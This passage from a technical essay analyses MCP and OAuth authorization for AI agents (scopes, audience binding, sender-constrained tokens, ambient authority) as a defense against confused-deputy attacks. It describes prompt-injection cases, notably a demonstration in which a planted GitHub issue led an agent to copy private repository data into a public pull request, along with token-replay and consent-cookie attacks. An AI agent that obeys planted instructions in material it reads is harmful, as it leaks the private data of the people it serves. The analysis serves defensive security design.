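Not every client handles step-up this way, or at all. *PAT Scope Filtering*, part of the documentation for GitHub's MCP server, describes the intended behavior, in which a user tries to create an issue, the client prompts for the missing scope, and the operation then succeeds. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor instead showed an insufficient-scope error and apparently required a full logout and a new consent. This is a single report, but it shows why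 a server's developers might prefer to request every scope at the start.

### Giving scopes up

MCP's authorization rules have no step that returns the client to `files:read` after the save. If the client has a refresh token, it can also keep the write scope after its access token expires by getting a new one with the same scopes.

An OAuth client can use a refresh token to request an access token with the same scopes or fewer, according to a passage of the standard quoted in a working-group message from Madden (2024). The assistant's client could save the file and then request a read-only token, but MCP doesn't require or suggest this.

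Even if the client did reduce the scope, the reduction would apply only to the access token. Hardt's standard requires a replacement refresh token to keep exactly the scope of the old one, so the client could regain write access at any time without asking the employee. Reducing the access token's scope protects against a thief who copies that token, but it protects less against a model that has read a planted instruction, unless the client's own code refuses to widen the scope again.

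Jia and Peng, who work at Huawei, call the leftover access "residual privilege". Their August 2026 Internet-Draft, which the standards body has not adopted, proposes that an agent plan its whole workflow first and then get consent for all the scopes at once. For a job that reads a document, updates it and creates calendar events, the agent would request `drive.write` and `calendar.write`, leaving out `drive.read` if the service's write scope includes reading. The user would see one consent page instead of several, and the job couldn't fail halfway for lack of a scope.

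The drawback is that the agent holds the calendar permission while it is still reading the document. Jia and Peng recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it when the workflow ends. They also warn of "blind signing", in which users approve a long list of permissions without understanding it, and suggest grouping the list by step. Theirs is the only proposal discussed here that specifies when an agent should lose a scope. However, it relies on the agent's software to give up scopes voluntarily, and on a plan that the agent may have to change after reading the document.

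Microsoft's *MCP02*, a guide to MCP security risks, describes how permissions also build up on the server side. Developers add permissions when a new feature needs them and rarely revisit them when they remove the feature. Since one MCP server often serves many users, the excess permissions can affect all of them.

The user can end access altogether. According to Cloudflare (2026), its users have had a page since April 2026 that lists every connected application with its permissions and lets them remove one with a click. But users have to remember to go there, and according to MCP's guidance, revoking a broad token interrupts every job that relies on it.

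### Letting someone else choose

Since August 2026, Cloudflare has let application developers mark scopes as optional, and users can deselect those on the consent page. Vargas and colleagues give the example of an application that requests `user-details.read`, `workers-scripts.write`, `workers-kv-storage.write` and `zone.read`, with the last two marked optional. The user can refuse the storage and zone permissions but must accept the other two or deny the whole request. The token contains only the scopes the user approved, so the application has to check which ones it received.

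Cloudflare introduced optional OAuth scopes partly because of MCP servers. Vargas and colleagues observe that such a server might request a broad set of permissions because an agent could in theory use them all, but most users wouldn't want an agent to have that much access. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), other services already offered partial consent, but Cloudflare's feature is new in letting developers choose which scopes a user may decline.

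That control is also the weak point, because it belongs to the party whose access the user wants to limit. Existing applications keep the old behavior until their developers opt in, and the page still grants the full request by default. If the assistant's developers marked `files:write` as optional, the employee could refuse write access to all 10,000 files but could not make a separate choice for budget.xlsx.

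Optional scopes also cause a problem during step-up authorization. One passage in the MCP specification instructs clients to combine the scopes in a new challenge with those they previously *requested*, although another refers to scopes previously *granted*. A client that follows the first passage will ask again for a scope the user has declined. On a consent page like Cloudflare's, the declined scope would reappear already selected.

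Some services let users choose particular resources without listing them in the scope string. Since April 2026, Cloudflare users have been able to choose which of their accounts an application can reach. Sourcegraph, which makes a code-search tool, notes that user tokens issued through a GitHub App, a type of GitHub integration, reach only the repositories to which the app has explicit access. An ordinary OAuth token with the `repo` scope has no such limit. These choices provide much of Property G at the level of accounts or repositories. The MCP specification doesn't prescribe how the authorization server works, so the company's login service could let the employee choose from a list of folders in the same way. But somebody would have to build the page for that choice, and a client would have no standard scope for requesting a single folder.

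An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the access decision from the user to an administrator, who sets a policy in the company's identity provider, the service through which employees log in to the company's applications. When an employee logs in to the assistant, the client receives a signed statement from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's own authorization server. The employee never sees a consent page for the document server. Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on 18 June that the extension was stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, Anthropic built it into Claude, and the first servers to support it included Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear.

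Carleton, one of MCP's core maintainers, argues that individual consent works badly in companies. Every employee has to connect every service by hand, security staff can't apply one policy, and people connect personal accounts to work tools by mistake. Central control fixes these problems, and an administrator may well be better than a hurried employee at judging whether to trust a server.

Replacing the consent page with an administrator's policy moves the decision about how much access to grant further from the task. The administrator can base access on an employee's groups and role, and on conditional rules. If the policy gives the finance department's assistants `files:read` on the document server, an employee's assistant gets access to all 10,000 files as soon as the employee logs in, before there is any task. The administrator can't know that today's task will need only budget.xlsx.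 The employee does know, but no longer sees a consent page that could offer a narrower choice.

### Evidence from public servers

Little of the available evidence shows how much access MCP scopes give in practice. The study by Zhou and colleagues is the largest measurement of remote MCP servers covered so far. It tested for nine types of flaw, including unsafe client registration, missing PKCE checks and authorization codes that can be reused, but none concerns the breadth of a scope. A server could pass every test and still offer only a single scope that covers everything it holds.

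In *Agent authorization, on the record*, Brennenstuhl publishes an open dataset that comes closer. Its "MCP auth atlas" compares 39 public servers with 23 requirements drawn from the July 2026 authorization rules. As of the latest observation, on 3 November 2026, the atlas had data for 611 of the 897 pairs of server and requirement (68%). A scanner that reads only public metadata had covered 36 of the servers. Each entry gives its date and method so that others can check it.

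Two of the atlas's requirements directly concern scopes. The first is that a server's metadata lists `scopes_supported`, and the second is that the server leaves `offline_access` out of the scopes it advertises, as MCP recommends. Both help predict what a client will request. But a server can meet the first requirement by listing a few scopes or by listing everything it can do. The metadata also doesn't show how many records a scope opens or whether the server enforces it. Brennenstuhl describes the project as an early preview with partial data, and 39 servers are few compared with the 2,428 with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues found.

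*OAuthHub (2026)* examined 62 ordinary web applications from Google's marketplace that use OAuth, and concluded that Google's scopes are too coarse, so applications have to fetch raw data and then filter out what they don't need. To check their assumptions about what data the applications fetch, the researchers selected 11 at random, created test accounts and used each one's main features. They also read the server code of three open-source applications, Zotero, Canvas and WordPress, to see which data it requested.

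For closed applications, the researchers could observe only browser traffic, not what passed between the applications' servers and Google. Their result also concerns programs with fixed features, where a developer who writes a filter can predict which data it will discard. When an agent fetches more than it needs, the model reads the extra data, which may affect its next tool call.

Since January 2026, GitHub's MCP server has also used the scopes in the user's token to filter the tools shown to the model (GitHub, 2026). The model is unlikely to call a tool it isn't shown, so the filter reduces mistakes as well as clutter. This works because tools, like scopes, correspond to kinds of action. The same filter can't limit the model to one of the 10,000 files, because `read_file` is a single tool that takes the choice of file as an argument.

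## Binding a token to one server

When a program uses an object capability, the object at the other end receives a message and whatever references the program chose to include. The object gains no power over anything else. In OAuth, by contrast, the client sends its access token to the server with every request. If that token is a bearer token that a second server also accepts, the first server can use it at the second.

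Suppose the company's login service issues tokens that don't specify which server they are for. To spare the employee a second consent page, the assistant gets one token with the scopes `files:read mail:send` and uses it everywhere. When it sends the summary, it gives the mail server a token that also gives access to 10,000 files. A dishonest operator of the mail server, or an intruder who can read its logs, can present the token to the document server, and the request will look as if it came from the assistant.

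Giving each server its own token prevents misuse at another server only if the tokens' scopes differ. A token with only the `mail:send` scope can't be used to read files. But some MCP servers use generic scopes such as `mcp:read`. If the document server and a canteen menu server both use that scope and trust the same login service, a token meant for the menu server could be used to read the files.

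In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, describes two ways an attacker can exploit reusable tokens. The attacker can break into a real server and collect the tokens it receives, or set up a counterfeit server and lure clients to it. The second attack requires a client that learns server addresses while running, as MCP clients normally do. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, a blog post about the rule MCP adopted in response, gives the example of a traveler who finds a hotel-booking server through a web search and pastes its address into an MCP client. The address has a capital I in place of the l in "travel". The impostor has copied the real server's metadata, so the traveler logs in at the real authorization server, and the client then sends the token to the impostor.

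### The resource parameter and the audience

The repair is a request parameter called `resource`, which Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, define as the address or other identifier of the service where the client wants to use the token. They observe that a scope usually expresses what access the client wants and not where it will use it. In the budget example, the client adds this to its request for consent:

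```
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fdocs.example.com%2Fmcp
```

The Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the parameter twice, once when it asks for consent and again when it redeems the authorization code. The value must be a full web address, so `docs.example.com` without `https://` is invalid.

The login service can show the address to the employee, refuse addresses it doesn't know, and restrict the token to that server. If the token is a JSON Web Token, a common signed format, the restriction goes into a field called `aud`, for audience. The contents of the assistant's token might look like this:

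```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4127",
  "aud": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796500000
}
```

The login service's signature covers all the fields, so nobody can change the audience afterwards. Other tokens are random strings with no readable contents. For those, the document server can get the audience by querying the login service.

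The document server must check that the token's audience is its own address and otherwise respond with status 401. This stops the hotel impostor because the client computes the parameter from the address it is about to contact. The impostor can therefore obtain only a token for the misspelled address, which the real server will reject.

A client can request one token for several servers. Campbell and colleagues explain that such a token carries every requested scope at every requested server, and that any of the servers can use it at the others. They encourage clients to name a single server per token. The user can still approve several servers on one consent page. In their example, a user approves access to a calendar and an address book together. The client exchanges the authorization code for a calendar token and later uses its refresh token to get one for the address book. The refresh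 token covers both services, but the client sends it only to the authorization server, so neither service receives it.

When the audience is set correctly, the token that the mail server receives works only at that server, where its operator already controls everything. The token no longer gives the server power over anything else, and in this respect it behaves like an object capability.

### Tokens for upstream services

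Many MCP servers relay requests to another service rather than storing data themselves. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) connected to an outside platform in this way. Suppose the document server relays requests to a commercial storage service. In the simplest design, the client would get a token for the storage service and send it to the document server, which would forward it unchanged.

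The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it to that service. The document server must reject a token meant for the storage service, and it must not forward a token meant for itself. MCP's security guidance gives several reasons. If the document server can't read the forwarded tokens, it can't tell its clients apart. The storage service's logs may show requests as coming from the wrong party, and the storage service may treat the token as already checked by the document server. Someone with a stolen storage token could also use the document server as a relay for extracting data.

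Unlike the replay attack, passthrough is a deliberate design choice by the server's developers. Audience checks stop both if every service performs them, because no token is then valid at two services.

The permitted design makes the document server an OAuth client of the storage service. The server gets its own token for each user, either through a separate consent or by token exchange. The logs and checks still work, but the document server is now a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it holds many people's authority and has to pick the right token for each request. If its developers choose the wrong token, or use one account for the whole company, an employee could use the server to read files that the storage service would otherwise refuse them.

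### When the authorization server ignores the request

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, resource indicators bind a token to its audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send the resource parameter even if the server doesn't support it. In the underlying OAuth standard, the authorization server should restrict the token's audience but doesn't have to, and it may use a more general audience than the client requested.

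McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, list what deployed authorization servers may do with the resource parameter in a client's request. Some ignore it and issue an unrestricted token, or one for a default server. Others accept only some of the requested resources or substitute their own. The standard response doesn't report any of this, and clients aren't supposed to read the token.

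They describe an attack that uses this gap. The attacker runs a server whose metadata lists the company's genuine login service and ordinary-looking scopes. The assistant connects and asks the login service for a token, with the attacker's address in the `resource` parameter. The login service ignores the address and shows the employee a familiar login page. The employee approves, and the assistant sends the attacker a token that works at other servers.

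A strict document server would reject that token if it had no audience. But if the login service puts one default audience into all its tokens and the document server accepts that audience, the stolen token passes the check. A strict server also has to reject the assistant's legitimate requests when their tokens lack an audience. WorkOS's *How to secure your MCP server with OAuth resource indicators* (2026) warns developers against accepting a missing or wrong audience just to get a connection working. According to WorkOS, some widely used platforms don't support resource indicators or reserve them for enterprise customers. WorkOS sells a product that supports them, so it has a reason to stress the point, but den.dev also called the parameter a "best-effort" mitigation because platform support is limited.

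McGuinness and colleagues propose that the authorization server return the accepted address along with the token, so the client can compare it with the address it requested. Their October 2026 draft has no formal standing in the IETF yet. Earlier IETF guidance objected to a similar idea because many OAuth clients omit security checks they are supposed to make. That objection also applies to this draft, but less strongly, because the new check would supplement audience restriction rather than replace it.

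Audience binding does not apply to many public servers because they don't use OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers in a live audit lacked it. Most of the audited servers had no authentication or relied on fixed tokens, some of which were predictable or empty. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on a much larger share of the servers they studied, so the figure depends heavily on the sample.

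### The consent-cookie attack

MCP's documentation has a section called "Confused Deputy Problem", but it covers a narrower attack than the name suggests. The attack affects MCP proxy servers, such as the document server that relays requests to a storage service. It requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier at the storage service for all its users and clients.
- The proxy lets unknown clients register automatically.
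- The storage service's authorization server sets a browser cookie after the first consent and skips the consent page when it sees the cookie again.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent separately for each client.

The employee connects the assistant in the normal way and gets the cookie. Later, an attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives an address at the attacker's site for the reply, and sends the employee a link that starts the consent procedure. When the employee clicks it, the proxy sends the browser to the storage service, which recognizes the cookie and the proxy's identifier and skips the consent prompt. The proxy then issues an authorization code and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can reach the employee's files through the proxy.

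An audience check can't stop this attack, because the attacker gets a genuine token for the right server. PKCE doesn't help either, since the attacker wrote the original request and knows its secret. MCP requires the proxy to show its own consent page before it sends the browser onward. The page must identify the client, the scopes and the address that will receive the reply, and the proxy must store approvals separately for each client.

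MCP has deprecated automatic registration, but proxies that still offer it remain exposed. Zhou and colleagues identified 2,428 OAuth servers, of which 1,118 advertised automatic registration. At most, that many could have been vulnerable through this route at the time, since the other three conditions must also hold.

*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem outside MCP too, for any "broker" that uses a single registration on behalf of many clients. According to the paper, the problem arises because the upstream authorization server can't tell which client the broker is acting for. The paper offers two remedies, a consent page at the broker or a separate upstream registration for each client. With separate registrations, the employee sees only one consent page per connection, but somebody has to register every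 client with every service.

The attack has the structure of Hardy's compiler story. The employee's earlier consent supplies the authority, and the attacker supplies an address. The cookie is ambient authority because the browser attaches it to requests for the storage service regardless of who wrote the link. The main difference is that Hardy's user named the file to overwrite, whereas this attacker names the recipient of the access, before any tool call.

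The consent page also falls short of the kind of repair Hardy wanted, because it checks which client is asking but keeps designation separate from authority. Separate registrations come closer, since the broker has to select a particular client's registration for each request. Either remedy can fix the cookie problem, but the proxy can still be led to use its authority on the wrong file.

Other writers use "confused deputy" more broadly. WorkOS applies it to forwarded tokens, as does MCP's guidance on passthrough. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, note that people typically use the term for any mismatch between the identity in a log and the party that acted. Like Hardy, they hold that ruling out confused deputies requires combining designation with authorization. A server can therefore meet every MCP requirement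 under the "confused deputy" heading and still have the problem Hardy described.

### Tokens that need a key

A thief who copies the assistant's document token can use it at the document server until it expires, even if the token's audience is correct. A sender-constrained token prevents this, because the server accepts the token only from a client that proves it holds a particular private key.

OAuth has two standard ways to do this. With mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection. The login service ties the token to the fingerprint of the client's public key, and the document server compares that fingerprint with the one from its own connection to the client. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines a method that works above the connection layer. The client generates a key pair and, for each request,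 signs a short proof that covers the HTTP method and the address, so a proof made for the mail server isn't valid at the document server.

A sender-constrained token resembles an SPKI certificate, which also grants authority to a key. But constraining the sender doesn't by itself limit the token to one server. The IETF guidance notes that a client can use the same token with mutual TLS at several servers, so audience restriction is still useful.

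The table compares the two defenses, assuming that the login service and all the servers implement them correctly.

| Attack | Does an audience check stop it? | Does a sender constraint stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server replays the assistant's token at the document server | Yes | Yes, the mail server lacks the key |
| A thief copies the document token and uses it at the document server | No | Yes, unless the thief also gets the key |
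| The document server forwards the client's token to the storage service | Yes | Yes, the document server can't prove possession |
| An attacker obtains a token through the consent cookie | No | No, the attacker can bind the token to a key of their own |
| A planted instruction makes the assistant open layoffs.docx | No | No, the assistant's client supplies the proof |

Zagidulin and Caballero argue that an agent can't be trusted to keep a key secret, because a clever prompt might extract it, and that a more predictable component should hold it. MCP suits this well, since the client's code can sign requests without showing the key to the model. But the code will also sign a request that the model makes under an attacker's influence. DPoP can't distinguish a request for one file from a request for another, because its proof covers only the address and method, which are the same for every tool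 call (`POST /mcp`), and not the file name in the body of the message.

MCP builds on *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), which was still a draft in September 2026. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, the draft recommends sender-constrained tokens but does not require them, and most OAuth deployments still issue plain bearer tokens. The IETF guidance also recommends sender-constrained tokens but allows for cases where architecture or performance rules them out. MCP's own rules prescribe the ordinary `Bearer` header.

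### A token for every document

Suppose each of the 10,000 files had its own web address, and the login service issued a separate token for each. The assistant would request access to `https://docs.example.com/files/budget.xlsx` and receive a token with that address as its audience. The OAuth standard allows this, because the `resource` parameter can identify a resource as well as a service. McGuinness and colleagues also say that an audience can be a single protected resource.

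Such a token would be close to a capability. It would identify one file and carry the authority to read it, so an assistant with only that token couldn't open layoffs.docx, even if it tried to follow a planted instruction to do so. Like giving each file its own scope, this would satisfy Property G (new resources can appear with their own permissions). The client would also have to select a token for each file, which would give Property D (no ambient authority) a practical effect. However, much of this protection would disappear if the client automatically fetched a token for any address the model wrote and the login service granted each one without asking the employee.

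The system would still lack Property A (no designation without authority), because the request would contain the file's address separately from the token, and anyone can write an address. SPKI certificates lack Property A for the same reason. The server could fix this by dropping the address and opening whichever file the token identifies. Presenting the token would then be the only way to point to a file. But the system would still lack Property F (access-controlled delegation), because the token would remain a string that a program can copy into any message.

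*Update to OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata Resource Identifier Validation* (McGuinness and Parecki, 2026) describes practical obstacles to binding a token to one server. When a server refuses a request and refers the client to its metadata, the existing standard requires the address in the metadata to match the requested address exactly. A service with a separate address for every user record may therefore need a separate metadata document for each. The client has to repeat discovery and the token request for every new address, and the authorization server may have to keep track of all the addresses. Even then, the authorization server may issue a token for the whole service, and the client has no standard way to find out.

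McGuinness and Parecki propose letting one metadata document cover every address that begins with the same path. A token for `/files/finance/` could then open everything in the finance folder, but nothing in `/files/personnel/`. This is a sensible compromise for ordinary web services, and access to one folder is a much smaller grant than access to a whole server. But the change is meant to let clients reuse tokens more widely, and a capability designer would want the opposite.

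MCP requires the parameter's value to identify the MCP server. Clients should give the most specific address they can, but even an address with a path, such as `https://docs.example.com/mcp`, identifies a server and not a file. A file such as `budget.xlsx` has no address of its own for the audience to match, because the client sends every tool call to the server's one address and names the file in an argument inside the message.

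A company could get around this by presenting each file as its own MCP server at a separate path, with a `read` tool that takes no file name. The assistant would connect only to the server for budget.xlsx, and the model's choice of tool would work much like a position in Dennis and Van Horn's capability list. MCP's rules seem to permit this, but the client would have to go through discovery and get a token separately for each file, which would be hard to justify for a job involving thousands of files.

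In MCP as people normally use it, audience binding does not strengthen Property A, since neither a server's address nor a file name carries any authority. It does strengthen Property D between servers, because no single token works for both the document server and the mail server, so the client must choose which token to use. Within the document server, one token covers all the files, so the client doesn't choose an authority when it opens a particular file. Audience binding likewise helps with Property G for servers but not for files, because a new server can have its own audience from the start, while a new file falls under tokens that clients already hold.

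## Naming a resource in a tool call without carrying the right to it

Within one server, the assistant presents the same token for every file it opens. Two calls to the document server, one for budget.xlsx and one for layoffs.docx, therefore differ in only one place:

| Part of the request | Who supplies it | Call for budget.xlsx | Call for layoffs.docx |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Authorization` header | The client's code | The employee's token | The same token |
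| Tool name | The model | `read_file` | `read_file` |
| `file` argument | The model | `budget.xlsx` | `layoffs.docx` |

The file name is ordinary text in the body of the message, though MCP lets a copy of it travel next to the token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client copies the tool's name into a header, and a server can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value too. If the document server marked `file`, the headers would include these lines:

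```http
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file
Mcp-Param-File: budget.xlsx
```

The header copies let gateways and load balancers route and inspect requests without parsing the body. The server must reject a request if the header and body values differ. This check compares the two copies of the file name, but it does not tie the name to the token. `resources/read`, which fetches a document directly, also leaves the two untied. It identifies the document by an address such as `file:///projects/myapp/config.json` and carries the token in a separate header.

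The assistant is using the document server the way a shell uses `cp`, by passing a name instead of an open file.

### The ambient-authority argument

Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when its user exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if it "deems the person worthy". Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by a software-security company, argues that MCP tool calls work like this. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

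1. The assistant's token pools authority that it obtained for several purposes.
2. The name of a resource can come from text the assistant has read, and not only from the user.
3. The server checks the name against everything in the pool, without regard to the current task.

If all three are true, anyone who can supply text that the assistant reads can try to use the employee's authority on a file they choose.

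Permissions pool within a session because step-up authorization normally adds new scopes to a token's existing ones. Semgrep describes pooling across servers as well. An assistant connected to a file system, a database, a mailbox and a command shell can use all four, so an instruction in an email can lead it to run a shell command. Separate tokens don't prevent this, because one model chooses among all the tools. Many organizations pool permissions further by running agents on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organizations do this, while only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own.

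Suppose a comment in budget.xlsx mentions that the staffing figures are in layoffs.docx. The model may reasonably decide to open that file too. Its request will look exactly like one the employee asked for, because the message doesn't record whether the name came from the employee, the spreadsheet or a search result. The document server therefore can't filter out planted instructions by looking for odd requests.

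The server then checks that the token has `files:read` and, if its developers followed MCP's guidance, that the employee may open layoffs.docx. Both checks succeed. Miller and colleagues observe that Hardy's compiler was supposed to have access to the billing file but used that access for the wrong purpose. The assistant does the same with layoffs.docx.

Tool calls lack Property A (no designation without authority), since anyone can write "layoffs.docx" without having the right to open it. Property D (no ambient authority) is harder to judge, because the answer depends on who counts as the subject. The client's code selects a token for each request, but the model selects a tool and a file name and never handles a token, so the authority is ambient for the model. Treating the model as the subject seems more useful here, because the model makes the decisions that an attacker tries to influence.

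### Replies on behalf of OAuth

An assistant that uses several servers chooses a token whenever it chooses a server, so its tokens are not entirely ambient. Miller and colleagues value such choices because a program that can distinguish its authorities can record what each one is for. But within the document server, the client uses the same token to produce the summary the employee requested and to follow instructions in a spreadsheet comment, so it can't label the token with a single purpose.

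OAuth scopes limit what kinds of action a token permits, so a token with only `files:read` can't delete anything. Semgrep therefore also overstates its case when it describes OAuth as controlling only whether a user may use a server.

Under OAuth, a careful server checks the employee's actual rights, which is valuable because a planted instruction then can't get the agent to open a file that the employee can't open. But the check doesn't protect files the employee can open, because it always succeeds for those. Tymshare's operating system also checked the compiler's actual rights, and the check succeeded because the compiler had a license to write in that directory.

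The employee also consented to `files:read`, which covers layoffs.docx, but they approved a kind of access before the assistant had read anything. The consent page couldn't show a file name that the assistant would find in a spreadsheet ten minutes later. A confirmation prompt before each call addresses the problem better because it can show the file name to the employee, who then decides whether to use the authority on that file.

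Some hosts ask the user to confirm each tool call. Claude Desktop does so by default, according to *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs' account of an attack on an agent. Invariant Labs adds that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figures. If so, the argument fails only for users who keep reading the prompts.

### Whether a token is a key

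Someone who accepts the ambient-authority argument could still consider an access token a cruder kind of capability. Of the four models Miller and colleagues distinguish, "capabilities as keys" fits best. Like a key, a bearer token is hard to forge and easy to copy, and each request combines it with a separate file name, as a person chooses both a key and a door.

Keys and bearer tokens also have matching properties. Both lack Property A and Property F (access-controlled delegation). Keys have Property D, and so does client code that picks a token for each server. A separate token for each file would add Property G (dynamic resource creation), which keys also have. Classifying tokens as keys would count in OAuth's favor, because Miller and colleagues rate keys as better than access lists at avoiding confused deputies, though not as good as object capabilities.

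But whether a token works as a key depends on how the server checks it. Suppose the employee moves to another department and loses the right to open layoffs.docx. If the document server checks only the token's scopes, the old token still opens the file, as a key would. If the server takes the employee's identity from the token and checks the file's access list, the same token no longer opens that file. It also starts working for any file that a colleague later shares with the employee.

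A token of this sort is more like a staff badge, which opens whichever doors the building's computer currently allows. MCP's security guidance favors this design and lists relying on scopes alone as a mistake. The advice is sound because changes to the employee's rights take effect immediately, but it also moves tokens away from the keys model and toward the doors without keys that Miller and colleagues use to explain ambient authority.

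If the server relies on scopes alone, a single token grants access to all 10,000 files. A tool call carrying that token can immediately open any file that a careless program could open by trying every capability it holds.

Semgrep proposes replacing the master key with smaller ones. Its design is for the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. An agent would request a capability for a particular task, such as reading one folder of quarterly reports for a few minutes, and each tool call would identify the capability it relies on:

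```json
{"name": "read_file",
 "arguments": {"path": "/reports/2025-Q1/summary.txt"},
 "capabilityId": "cap_7f3a9b"}
```

The server would reject any path outside the folder. Property D would then partly hold within a server, because the agent would select an authority for each call. Despite its name, `capabilityId` is still a key, because the path is a separate string that anyone can write. A planted instruction could therefore direct the agent to any file covered by a capability the agent already holds.

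### What one public issue led an agent to disclose

Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server, through which agents can read and change code repositories. GitHub describes the server as letting agents browse code "across any repository you have access to". The demonstration account had a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal information. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent.

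The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

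The demonstration closely fits the ambient-authority argument. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could reach the private data because the server uses the user's account. The job required access to only one repository, but the agent could reach all the user's repositories. The attacker's text directed the agent to the others, and GitHub allowed the requests because the user had the right to read them.

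Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) on Hardy's compiler describe this as a gap between permission and authority. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file but could make the compiler write to it. Likewise, the attacker had no permission to read the private repositories but could make the agent publish their contents.

Giving each server its own token would not have helped. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. GitHub's server provided all three, so the attack did not need a second server.

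Invariant Labs says that the server's code had no bug and concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server. The company sells monitoring tools for agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, but GitHub's server does seem to have been built to accept these requests. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that developers can avoid the attack by carefully checking and approving what the agent does.

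GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote MCP server now scanned tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access credentials, and by default blocked any calls that contained them. GitHub acknowledged that this won't stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have let the demonstration's pull request through, because a salary isn't a credential.

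GitHub (December 2025) described filters that remove text a human reader wouldn't see but a model might follow. It also described "lockdown mode", which limits what the agent sees in public repositories to content from people with push access, who can change the code directly. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (August 2026), a hands-on check of the feature, describes the same rule.

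Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted issue if the attacker had no push access. But it also hides genuine bug reports written by outsiders, the kind the user in the demonstration had asked the agent to read. That is a serious drawback for a project that depends on reports from the public.

These measures limit what the agent reads and what it can publish, but not what the token permits, though the August announcement advises users to choose tokens with the least privilege they need.

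### What a grant for one repository would change

A commenter in an online discussion of the demonstration, *GitHub MCP exploited*, was unimpressed by the attack, pointing out correctly that GitHub's fine-grained access tokens can already be restricted to a single repository. With a token for the Pac-Man repository alone, the agent could still have read the planted issue and tried to follow its instructions, but GitHub would have refused every request for a private repository, however thoroughly the issue misled the model.

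However, the user has to set this up. In the installation instructions for the local version of its server, GitHub tells users to create a token with the permissions they "feel comfortable granting" their AI tools. Someone who works on ten repositories will probably create one token for all ten to avoid switching tokens whenever they change repositories.

Invariant Labs suggests a rule that has a similar effect without a new token. Once the agent has used a tool on one repository, a monitor checks the `owner` and `repo` arguments of each later call in the session and blocks calls to any other repository. This would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent began with the public repository. But the rule covers only tools that have those arguments, and if a planted instruction influences the agent's first call, it also influences which repository the agent may use.

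An agent with a grant for only one repository can still do damage there. The planted issue could lead it to open a misleading pull request or, if the token allowed code changes, to introduce a security flaw. Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities don't stop an attacker who influences only what a deputy writes. The grant also doesn't protect private information from another source, such as a file the agent read from the document server earlier in the conversation.

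Some jobs also need more than one repository. If the user asks the agent to fix the public game using notes in a private repository, even the narrowest grant sufficient for the job covers both, and the agent could again copy private text into a public pull request.

Object capabilities would not have prevented the leak either if the agent had started with a reference to every repository. Hardy's customer would have needed a capability to the billing file, but an agent also accepts prose, which can describe something the agent already holds a reference to, such as "the owner's other projects". The model can then match the description to one of its references and use it. For an agent that reads text from strangers, Property A therefore provides much less protection if the agent holds many references than if it holds only the few its task requires.

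### Shopping carts and state handles

In the GitHub case, nobody planned to separate a repository's name from the right to read it, but MCP's designers deliberately made the same sort of separation for one kind of identifier.

Until July 2026, a server that needed to remember a shopping cart between calls could attach it to the client's session. Madabhushi points out in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (2026) that the `checkout` tool needed no arguments in this design, so neither an approval prompt nor an audit log showed which cart the agent was paying for.

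Session length also varied by client. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one from launch to exit. Depending on the client, a shopping cart stored in the session could disappear before the next call or turn up in an unrelated conversation. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 2.5% kept application data by session.

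A server now creates a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping cart, and returns it to the model, which passes it as an ordinary argument in later calls. The model can use two carts at once, or let several helper agents fill the same cart, each with its own browser. Each call also identifies the cart it affects, so handles improve designation though they carry no authority.

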